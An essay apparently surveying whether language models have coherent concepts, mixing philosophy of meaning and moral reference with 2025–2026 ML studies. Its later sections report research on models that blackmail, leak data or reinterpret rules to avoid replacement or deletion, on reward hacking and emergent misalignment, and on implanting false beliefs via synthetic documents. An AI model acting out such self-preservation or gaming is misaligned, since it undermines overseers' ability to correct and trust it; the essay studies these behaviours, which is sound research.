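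Most of these disagreements weren't random. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each, a model gave its most common verdict about 92% of the time. But the results depend a lot on the wording and choice of tests. GPT-4o, which had often been inconsistent in the 2025 study, was almost perfectly consistent on several of the new tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to how consistent the best models are now.

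More surprisingly, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher consistency scores repeated more of the medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after a correction for medical knowledge. But they compared only ten models, and within any one model, the concepts it used most consistently were not the ones it got wrong most often. Much of the link also depends on one test, which counts a model as consistent if it gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it.

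Some inconsistencies involve inferences that hardly anyone would reject. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes how a model might rate "a person breathing" plausible and "a dentist breathing" implausible. Boghossian asked whether being rich is part of what "dentist" means, but being a person is surely a better candidate. The model may lack a proper concept of a dentist, or it may misapply "plausible" because people rarely write that a dentist is breathing. We could check by asking the model directly whether dentists breathe.

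Measured comparisons with people come from other kinds of task. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with human results on 13 psychological tests. In one, the participant sees a series of items and says whether each matches the item a certain number of steps back. Some items are lures, which match an item at the wrong distance. Both people and models wrongly report matches more often for lures than for comparable non-lures, but models also raise far more false alarms than people on ordinary items. Larger models weren't consistently closer to people. So human inconsistency doesn't show that models are inconsistent in the same way, although these tests concern memory and confidence more than the use of concepts.

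### One law of gravity or five?

A physicist who has the concept of force can use it on problems unlike the ones in the textbook. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this ability in a network they had trained on planetary orbits from ten million simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. In Newton's mechanics, those positions depend on a gravitational force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two bodies' masses and r is the distance between them.

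The researchers trained the network further on examples of this force and tested it on other cases. A few examples should have been enough if the network already calculated something like force to predict orbits, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas then found a different law in each of five samples of the network's answers. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When the researchers instead used a simple model with access to the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

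Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which would fit the idea of several local concepts. But all five formulas describe the same network's answers, and the search returns a formula even when the answers follow no simple law, so the formulas may be five bad descriptions of one untidy rule. The experiment is better evidence that the network lacked Newton's concept than that it had five others.

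The team's results for Othello point more clearly to one different concept, which seems closer to BOARD WITH THESE LEGAL MOVES than to BOARD. The team trained networks to predict moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. In other new tasks, the networks were also more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This concept is enough for predicting legal moves, just as the concept WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL is enough for a model to match raters' marks perfectly.

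*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) later found a coherent concept in the case of the planets too. It traced part of the original failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use, and measured with linear probes how well its internal activity encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse and the force on the planet.

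| Past positions available | Variation in the ellipse's shape explained | Variation in force explained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | about 90% |
| 2 | about 90% | 99.9% |

Given 100 positions, the network apparently fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler might have done. Given two, it had too little of the path to fit an ellipse well and calculated something close to Newton's force. The extra positions made the network's predictions more accurate but moved its concept further from Newton's. The two approaches would give different predictions if another large planet passed nearby, because the orbit would no longer be an ellipse.

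Each network encoded some information about both quantities, and the probes alone can't show which it used. Still, the result changes how we should interpret the earlier failure, because a network that does badly on questions about force may have a consistent concept of something else.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can give consistent answers without producing them in a unified way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent, the standard method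 of adjusting a network's weights little by little to reduce its errors.

The pictures look identical, but the networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, patterns with matching left and right halves appear in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, the two halves don't match until the final layer, and changing a weight merely distorts the picture.

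Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because separate mechanisms do the same job in different places, and *entangled*, because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, for instance, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three attempts it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean that its counting mechanisms had merged or that it had acquired enough separate ones to cover both cases.

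Another of their examples is easier to explain as bad application. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list without changing the others, but it failed when the list was a sentence. It changed "I am" to "You are", although it had been told to leave the second word alone. A tendency to produce grammatical English would explain this even if GPT-4o used a single method for finding positions in a list.

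The skull example also doesn't show what happens with more data. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network that had to draw millions of skulls might do best with one mechanism for symmetry. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when independent hidden factors produced the training sequences, transformers represented the factors separately, even when they had enough room to represent every combination jointly. This is some evidence against entanglement, but weaker evidence against fracture, since a network could keep colour and number apart and still have two mechanisms for counting.

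Training can also encourage a more regular internal organisation. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to reconstruct the internal activity of the first, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to reconstruct. The resulting network drew nearly the same butterfly as an ordinary one but had more regular patterns inside.

The method also helped transformers learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In one run without it, a transformer learned its training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve problems it hadn't seen. The method cut the median number of steps needed to solve unseen problems to about a twelfth. This is good evidence that regular organisation helps a network generalise, at least in a subject with such regular rules.

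An inferential role theorist who ignores networks' inner workings would have to credit two networks with the same concepts if they gave the same answers to everything. But the networks could still differ internally, and that difference could show when someone changes them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as a case in which two representations agree on all the observed data but disagree under intervention. For example, if a model uses one internal state for "harmful" both when it flags requests and when it gives advice, correcting that state should change both behaviors. If it uses two separate states, its developer could correct the flags without improving the advice.

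### How far an implanted fact spreads

Researchers who edit what models have learned regularly run into this problem. Early tests of edited facts mostly checked whether a model would repeat the new fact and draw simple conclusions from it. Ordinary training also leaves odd gaps. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A".

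Later tests go much further. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To see how far the change spread, they had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had another model argue against the implanted fact for four turns.

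| Method | Did the fact affect related answers? | Did it survive challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Usually | Often not |
| Direct editing of the model's weights | Rarely | Rarely |
| Training on synthetic documents | Usually | Usually, unless the fact was obviously false |

The third method used 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that another model had written as if the fact were true. The researchers mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Direct editing had the opposite fault, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the rest.

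The documents' success suggests that many of a model's beliefs about baking are connected, which is hard to explain if the model has a separate concept of a cake for each task. But there are exceptions. One model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated it.

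This could mean that the model had two local concepts of gravity, or that it had one concept and took different attitudes to what it was told about gravity. A physics student does the second when solving problems about an imaginary universe and saying afterwards that the law isn't true. Slocum and colleagues found a hint of something similar when a probe that could tell many of the implanted falsehoods from true statements turned out to rely partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios.

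It isn't always clear how far a change should spread. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, either the length of the year would change or something else would have to keep it the same. To settle such questions in advance, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs for each false fact, describing a world in which it was true. Quine argued that people can accommodate a new claim by revising different beliefs, and the same applies to a model. A surprising answer about the length of the year might only mean that the model revised a different belief from the one we had in mind.

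Two later studies found more limits. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two approaches that had worked best, by training a model on synthetic documents to accept whatever facts a special part of its prompt contained. The model accepted these facts more readily than it would have from a prompt alone, but it still abandoned them when someone argued with it over several turns.

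Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied beliefs about *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test without doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, apparently because they associate reward hacking with bad conduct in general. Jose and Stastny tried to break the association in advance with documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably and were more approving of their own. But when further training taught them to reward hack, the wider misbehaviour appeared anyway. Telling the models during that training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

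So the documents changed the models' statements about reward hacking but not what the models later learned from it. The documents were better at creating new associations than at overriding old ones, at least at the scale Jose and Stastny tested. A company could probably teach its model that a newly discovered solvent is harmful more easily than it could undo a link between harm and what raters notice. To check whether it had succeeded, the company would have to look at what the model learns next as well as the model's statements about harm.

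## Are value concepts fixed by their role in deciding what to do?

Training on documents can change what a model says about reward hacking without changing much else. We expect a person's use of a word such as "wrong" to affect what they do as well as what they say. A person who accepts that it would be wrong to read a friend's diary normally intends not to read it. If they read it anyway, we suspect that they were weak-willed or never really accepted it. In Sellars's terms, "wrong" has a characteristic move from language to action, as well as moves between sentences.

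Chrisman (2017), in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, sketches part of this role. Someone who believes that an act causes unnecessary suffering tends to conclude that it is wrong. Someone who believes that it is wrong tends to intend not to do it, and to prefer that others don't either. The word "frequent" has no similar links to intention and preference.

The link to action might explain why nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "good". G. E. Moore pointed out that whatever definition a philosopher offers, such as "produces the most pleasure", someone who understands all the words can still ask whether what produces the most pleasure is good. We would expect the question to stay open if "good" has a link to motivation that the words in the definition lack. Not everyone accepts that this link is part of the meaning of "good". Vayrynen (2022), in *Practical Commitment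 in Normative Discourse*, notes that philosophers usually assume it is and rarely defend the assumption.

### From a rule to a relation

Ralph Wedgwood proposed in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) that a moral term's role in practical reasoning gives the term its meaning and also determines which property or relation, if any, it stands for. Wedgwood's example was the comparison "x is, all things considered, a better thing for me to do than y". A 2007 book extended the approach to "ought", where the rule leads roughly from "I ought to do x" to an intention to do x. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, explains the 2001 version, which has a single basic rule:

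*If I accept that x is a better thing for me to do than y, this commits me to intending x rather than y, supposing I do either.*

"Commits" means that if the acceptance is rational, so is the intention. People sometimes break the rule through weakness of will, but they can still have the concept, because having it requires only a general disposition to follow the rule.

The rule mentions a judgement and an intention but nothing in the world, so Wedgwood explains reference with a further step adapted from Christopher Peacocke. Suppose people apply a concept when they see green things, and infer "coloured" from it. Peacocke would assign it the property of being green, because this makes their beliefs true and their inference a good one. Wedgwood holds that intentions, like beliefs, can be correct or incorrect, and that "better" refers to whatever makes the rule both *valid* and *complete*.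 The rule is valid if, whenever the judgement is correct, the intention is the only correct one. It is complete if the intention is correct only when the judgement is.

For example, suppose Nadia can visit a friend in hospital or see a film, and the correct intention is to visit. If "better" referred to being more enjoyable, the rule would be invalid, because she could correctly judge the film better and be led to an incorrect intention. If "better" referred to being better *and* keeping a promise, the rule would be incomplete, because it can be correct to visit a friend without having promised to. According to Wedgwood, only the relation of being a better thing to do makes the rule both valid and complete.

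Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, reply to Wedgwood that someone could follow the rule perfectly without being sensitive to anything in the world. For example, a person who tossed a coin to decide which option to call "better", and always intended to do that one, would never break the rule. It is hard to see why this person's word "better" should refer to a real relation between actions.

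Wedgwood answers that there are independent reasons to think moral concepts refer to something, and that the rule only determines what they refer to. Sinclair objects that if the rule cannot secure reference on its own, two people could master the same rule while only one of them referred to anything. Similarly, the rules for "not" may settle what it means, but few people would say that "not" stands for a property of things. Sinclair concludes that practical role does fix moral concepts, but that a moral judgement is a motivational state, closer to a desire than to a belief about some property. Philosophers call this view *non-cognitivism*.

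I think the objection shows that the rule doesn't fix reference by itself. Wedgwood's derivation also uses facts about which intentions are correct. The rule can select a relation if such facts exist, but not otherwise.

### Moral Twin Earth

The main rival account applies the causal theory of reference to morality. On Richard Boyd's version, "right" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains that, on this view, if maximising happiness regulates our practices of praise, then "right" refers to maximising happiness.

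Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment against this view in the early 1990s. In it, people's use of "right" on Earth tracks which acts have the best consequences, while on Moral Twin Earth it tracks which acts respect certain duties. The word otherwise works the same way on both planets. People intend to do what they call "right", praise others for doing it and teach their children to do it.

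Now a traveller from each planet considers breaking a promise in order to do slightly more good elsewhere. The Earthling says this is right, and the Twin Earthling says it isn't. If Boyd's theory is correct, both statements are true, because the act has the property that regulates the Earthling's word and lacks the one that regulates the Twin Earthling's. The theory therefore implies that the travellers don't disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not".

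Most people who hear the story think that the travellers disagree. The contrast with Putnam's original case makes this more persuasive. If Sally and her twin argued about whether water is H2O, they could drop the argument once they learned that their lakes contain different liquids. The moral travellers could learn everything about what regulates each other's words and still argue about whether to break the promise. They share the word's role in guiding action, so that role seems to give them a common subject. Sinclair concludes that the meaning of a moral concept is in the head, which is the opposite of the lesson Putnam drew from his case.

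Defenders of causal theories have several replies:

- *The intuition is unreliable.* Jorn Sonderholm argued for this in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend their argument against him.
- *People can disagree without sharing a meaning.* The travellers want different things done about the promise, and that is a real conflict even if both their sentences are true.
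- *Moral terms refer to a different sort of kind.* *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) argues that they work much like "water" but pick out moral kinds instead of natural ones. A definition of "good" would then be a discovery that current usage doesn't settle, so the travellers could be arguing about the same thing.

The second reply seems the strongest. On this reply, the practical role explains the disagreement but not what the words refer to. Sinclair's non-cognitivism similarly explains the disagreement by the travellers' opposed attitudes. So the thought experiment is good evidence that a shared role matters more than shared causes in moral argument, but much weaker evidence that words with a shared role refer to the same property.

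The argument may also be weaker for harm than for rightness. Sean Holland extended it to theories on which moral value depends on people's responses, somewhat as colour does. Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, argues that this extension fails for similar theories of more basic notions such as harm and benefit.

### Why blame might pick out one property

In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) tries to explain how a concept's practical role could determine which property it refers to. In the role he uses, judging that an act is wrong makes a thinker blame the person who did it, unless there was an excuse, and judging that it isn't wrong stops the thinker from blaming them. Citizens of the imaginary Utilitas blame people for producing less pleasure than they could have, while citizens of the imaginary Kantopia blame people for acting in ways that they couldn't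 will everyone to act. Williams needs to explain why the word "wrong" should refer to the same property in both communities.

On Davidson's approach, the best interpretation makes a speaker's commitments true as far as possible, which would favour interpreting "wrong" in Utilitas as FAILS TO MAXIMISE PLEASURE. Williams instead looks for the interpretation on which the speaker responds best to good reasons. Assuming for the sake of argument that the Kantopians are right about morality, we can compare three interpretations of a thoughtful citizen of Utilitas.

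| If "wrong" in Utilitas means … | the citizen's moral beliefs are … | the citizen's pattern of blame is … |
|---|---|---|
| FAILS TO MAXIMISE PLEASURE | true | unreasonable, because this is no reason to blame anyone |
| DECEIVES FOR SELFISH ENDS | often false | unreasonable, because an act without this feature may still deserve blame |
| WRONG | often false, but reasonable | reasonable |

The third interpretation is best because it makes sense of both the blame and the beliefs. An intelligent person can reach a mistaken moral theory through careful thought and discussion, so false moral beliefs can be reasonable. Williams points out that the argument has the same form if we assume a different moral theory, or a role based on deciding instead of blaming. He also argues that naturalness couldn't fix what "wrong" means, because a community of egoists might use the word for a property that is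 just as natural.

The argument has limits. Williams imagines Suzy, who blames people for what she calls "wrong" but also infers "wrong" directly from "doesn't maximise pleasure". This inference is basic to how she uses the concept, rather than a conclusion she reached by reflection. If her word means WRONG, the inference is unreasonable. If it means FAILS TO MAXIMISE PLEASURE, it is unreasonable for her to blame people on that basis. Williams thinks her word has no determinate reference, which seems right.

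Williams also assumes that moral reasons apply to everyone, whatever their aims. If they apply only to agents with certain aims, the argument shows only that "wrong" refers to the same property for those agents. Like Wedgwood, Williams derives what a concept refers to from its role together with facts about what there is good reason to do. Dogramaci (2021) criticises the attempt to establish moral disagreement by maximising the rationality we attribute to people.

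### "Ought" and "ought*"

In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), Matti Eklund asks what would follow if practical role did not fix reference. Eklund imagines a community with a word, "ought*", that guides action exactly as our "ought" does but refers to a different property. Suppose we know that we ought to keep a promise, and they know that one ought* to break it. The two communities will act differently, even though neither has made a mistake.

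Asking which word we should go by doesn't settle the matter, because "should" is one of our words. We can say that we ought to do what we ought to do, and they can say, just as truly, that one ought* to do what one ought* to do. If we say that our concept is the privileged one, they can say that theirs is privileged*. If "privileged" is purely descriptive, the claim doesn't seem to answer the question. Eklund borrows Tristram McPherson's phrase "alarming symmetry" for this situation. It needn't trouble a realist who thinks only that there are objective facts about what we ought to do, since there could also be objective facts about what one ought* to do. It is a problem for realists who also want reality itself to favour some actions over others.

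Wedgwood or Williams could deny that such a community is possible, because any word with the role of "ought" would refer to what our "ought" refers to. Eklund finds it mysterious how a role in guiding action could fix what a word refers to, and adds that a similar problem would remain even if it did. Another community might have a whole system of action-guiding concepts whose roles don't match ours, and we could still wonder which system to use.

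Making the role more detailed doesn't help. Eklund considers R. M. Hare's attempt to derive a moral theory from the features of moral judgements: they prescribe actions, apply to everyone in the same situation and override other considerations. A role this specific might narrow down what "ought" refers to. But the more specific it is, the easier it becomes to imagine people who guide their lives by concepts with a slightly different role, so the added detail may create more alternatives to "ought".

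Some philosophers think the remaining question of what to do calls for a decision and has no factual answer. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) similarly treats the underlying problem as one about action rather than truth or reference.

### Describing harm and deciding by it

An anthropologist can learn which acts an island community calls taboo, predict its verdicts on new cases and follow its arguments, without being at all inclined to avoid those acts. The anthropologist has a concept of what the islanders call taboo, but the islanders also use their own concept to decide what to do.

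A model that reasons fluently with "wrong" could be in the anthropologist's position. It might have a concept of what people call wrong but lack one with the practical role of "wrong". The difference is less sharp with "harmful", because the word describes as well as evaluates. A surgeon can judge that an operation will do some harm and rightly go ahead. But people normally count harm as a reason against an action, and a model might describe harm accurately and give it no weight. This model has only part of our concept of harm if practical role belongs to the concept; otherwise it has the whole concept and is indifferent to harm. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, and experiments are needed to find out whether real models act on the values they describe.

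A model could also have the practical role without the right description. Suppose the state that flags harmful requests also makes the model refuse them. If the model moves directly from "raters would mark this" to refusing, and nothing could lead it to question that step, it resembles Suzy, and its concept may have no determinate reference. A second model might treat the raters' opinion as evidence and discount it when a request uses jargon they wouldn't understand. If we can credit this model with beliefs and reasons at all, Williams's approach favours interpreting its concept as referring to what is really wrong to help with, even when its verdicts are mistaken.

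## Does teaching the reasons for a value change how a model applies it?

A model that goes straight from "raters would mark this" to refusing has a rule but no reason for it. Its developer could try to supply the reason by training it on text that explains the rule's purpose, which would add links between a value and the conduct that follows from it. Several teams tried this in 2026, and their experiments are the closest yet to a direct test of whether a richer inferential role changes how a model applies a concept.

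Most of this work starts from a document that describes how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Developers usually teach the contents through *alignment fine-tuning*, further training on examples of the behaviour they want, but the same examples can fit several reasons for behaving that way.

### One set of preferences, two explanations

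Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage before the examples, so that training has three steps:

1. The model learns to predict ordinary text, as usual.
2. It then trains on a large, varied set of synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the study, these include internal memos, blog posts and case studies.
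3. Finally, it trains on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec requires.

The team's simplest experiment used cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese preferences.

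The first copy preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies given the documents but not trained on the cheese preferences showed the same tendencies more weakly, so the cheese examples also contributed to the effect.

The Decoder adds that the training documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because having the two appear together wasn't enough. An inferential role theorist should welcome this, since it suggests that the models needed a step from reason to conclusion and not just an association.

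The documents helped to select one of two concepts that Llama already had. It had learned from ordinary text what is affordable and what is American, so it could apply either concept to paintings or trains once training had connected that concept with its preferences. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations can create a concept.

That might be all the company with the flagging model needs, provided its model has already learned both HARM and WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL. The company could write documents explaining that the model flags requests because they could injure people, and that the raters' marks are only evidence of this, then train the model on the same marks as before. But the cheese preferences fitted both explanations equally well, while the marks fit WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL slightly better than HARM. The cheese experiment doesn't show whether an explanation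 would still work when the examples fit the other concept better.

### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tried the method on *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acting on its own does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The team's spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, quite unlike the test.

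| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the comparison method, which follows part of an OpenAI technique called deliberative alignment. Its examples include reasoning, so the results suggest that reading about the reasons first adds something to training on such examples. They don't show how training with reasons compares with training without them. Li and colleagues report that neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result, although 14% on Qwen3-32B isn't very far from 7%.

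The documents also helped more when the models received few fine-tuning examples. With them, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same result, and Qwen3-32B needed a tenth as many when the examples included reasoning. These figures exclude the documents themselves, which came to 41 million *tokens* (the words and parts of words that a model processes). When the team increased the number of examples to as many as 80,000, the comparison method did as well on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero.

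So a model can apparently reach the same behaviour on this test through explanations or through enough examples with reasoning. The two methods might still differ on a harder test, but here both results were too close to zero to show a difference. The Decoder also notes that the study covered only one form of misalignment and didn't check whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for its results.

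### Explained rules and longer rules

To find out what kind of text helps most, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave the rules without explanation. The second explained the values behind each rule. The third split each rule into many narrower rules and was as long as the second. They then gave the models equal amounts of training on each spec.

The explanations and the extra rules both reduced harmful behaviour in the email test, which is evidence against the view that models need reasons and that rules are useless. The result still fits inferential role semantics reasonably well, because a more specific rule also adds to the inferences a model can draw. For example, a rule against irreversible actions has a richer role once the model has learned which actions count as irreversible.

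The difference was clearer in how the models applied the rules. Models taught rules without reasons sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. The Decoder describes models that treated their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was supposed to prevent.

| Spec | Misuse of rules, Qwen2.5-32B | Misuse of rules, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Longer list of rules | 12% | 2% |
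| Explained rules | 2% | 0% |

This part of the study bears most directly on applying a concept correctly. The model that objects to its own deletion has missed the point of the rule, though it may be using the word "irreversible" correctly, since deleting a model may well be irreversible. An explanation can cover a misuse that nobody thought to forbid, while a list of rules covers it only if one of them happens to apply.

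Explanations can be specific and still change how a model applies a value. The Decoder reports that specific guidance worked better than general principles, such as an instruction to behave like an ethical human.

### Good behaviour with and without good reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe similar work on Anthropic's own models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested the models with *honeypots*, invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

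The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts by giving the assistant extra instructions, which they removed before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant was more likely to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation.

| Added training data | Misaligned actions |
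|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 15% |
| Assistant resists and reasons about ethics, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user with an ethical problem, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

In the advice conversations, the user could gain something by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant only gives advice. Training on these conversations made the model act better in its own dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth as much data as the largest honeypot set. The model also did better in a broader automated check of its behaviour. If it had separate concepts of blackmail for advising people and for acting, we wouldn't expect the training to transfer so well.

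The team made the advice in several stages and tested the effect of leaving one out. Without the stage that improved the users' questions, the rate rose only to 2%. Without the last stage, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the rate rose to 19%, almost as high as with no added training. So the content of the answers matters a great deal, not just whether they talk about ethics.

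The reasons may not account for the whole effect. Rewriting an answer to fit a constitution can change its tone, its attention to detail and the advice itself, as well as the reasons it gives. The extra instructions for the honeypot transcripts may also have changed several things at once. A cleaner test would keep the advice fixed and vary only the explanation, just as the cheese experiment kept the preferences fixed. The "reasoning" here is the explanation that the assistant gives the user. The team turned off the model's private reasoning in these datasets, so the results don't show that the stated reasons led the model to act as it did.

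### Reciting a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one series of tests, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate comparison, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

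The team warns that a model might memorise a constitution without internalising it. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to answer open questions better and blackmail less, which is some evidence against pure memorisation. But these models were trained on different mixtures and amounts of documents, so all three scores may have improved for the same reason. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and much better-behaved model.

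*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from a team at Google DeepMind, adapted both groups' methods to Gemini 3 Flash and measured the results on four tests unlike the training data. Training on example conversations helped on all four tests, and training on documents helped on most. But the team's early models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

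This is a partial replication by another company on a different model. The team spent weeks without getting good results from the documents, and some of its models lost other abilities. In one failed attempt, the team wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of unclear questions. The trained model then asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they were consistent with both ALWAYS ASK and ASK WHEN THE QUESTION IS UNCLEAR. The team's most successful document also explained how to balance the traits and when not to follow them, but the team didn't test whether this was why it worked.

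An earlier OpenAI experiment, reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), had discouraging results. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that faced a choice and behaved well, and another copy on documents about systems that behaved badly. The two copies differed as expected on questions close to the documents, but the difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and tasks. On one test of concern for people's wellbeing, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better.

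This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, whose method came later and used documents about a spec. A lack of reasons can't fully explain OpenAI's result, because its documents did explain why the AI system made its choice. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI followed the documents with training in mathematics, coding and reasoning that included no examples of aligned behaviour. Li and colleagues also got much weaker results from documents alone. Both findings suggest that a model has to connect the reasons with its own conduct. In Sellars's terms, this means adding departures from language to action, as well as moves within language.

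OpenAI has since adopted a similar aim. Its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge cases that their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new ways to train models on these values but hasn't shared results yet. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that the five values are still rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

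### When a bad lesson spreads

Narrow training can also make a model behave worse in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked about other subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that how often the original model gave such answers depended heavily on the questions: 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance.

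Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This resembles the cheese experiment, because the models produced the same code for different apparent reasons and learned different general lessons.

One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about who would produce them. Secretly giving people unsafe code suggests that someone is untrustworthy in other ways, while showing it to students in a lesson doesn't. Alternatively, training may simply change internal directions that serve the narrow task and also happen to affect other behaviour, without the model inferring anything about who produced the examples.

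Nadaf studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful training, he gave it identical answers, telling it once that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was careful. He used the difference in the model's internal activity to identify a small set of directions, which were much the same across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked these directions during harmful fine-tuning, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions made no difference. When he added the directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned.

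These results suggest that the model already had something like a representation of a reckless speaker, and that harmful training used it. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so blocking them didn't separate the two lessons. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of the security course in the model's answers. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The expected difference did appear in a measurement of the first training step, but the stated reason had no visible benefit, at least for this model.

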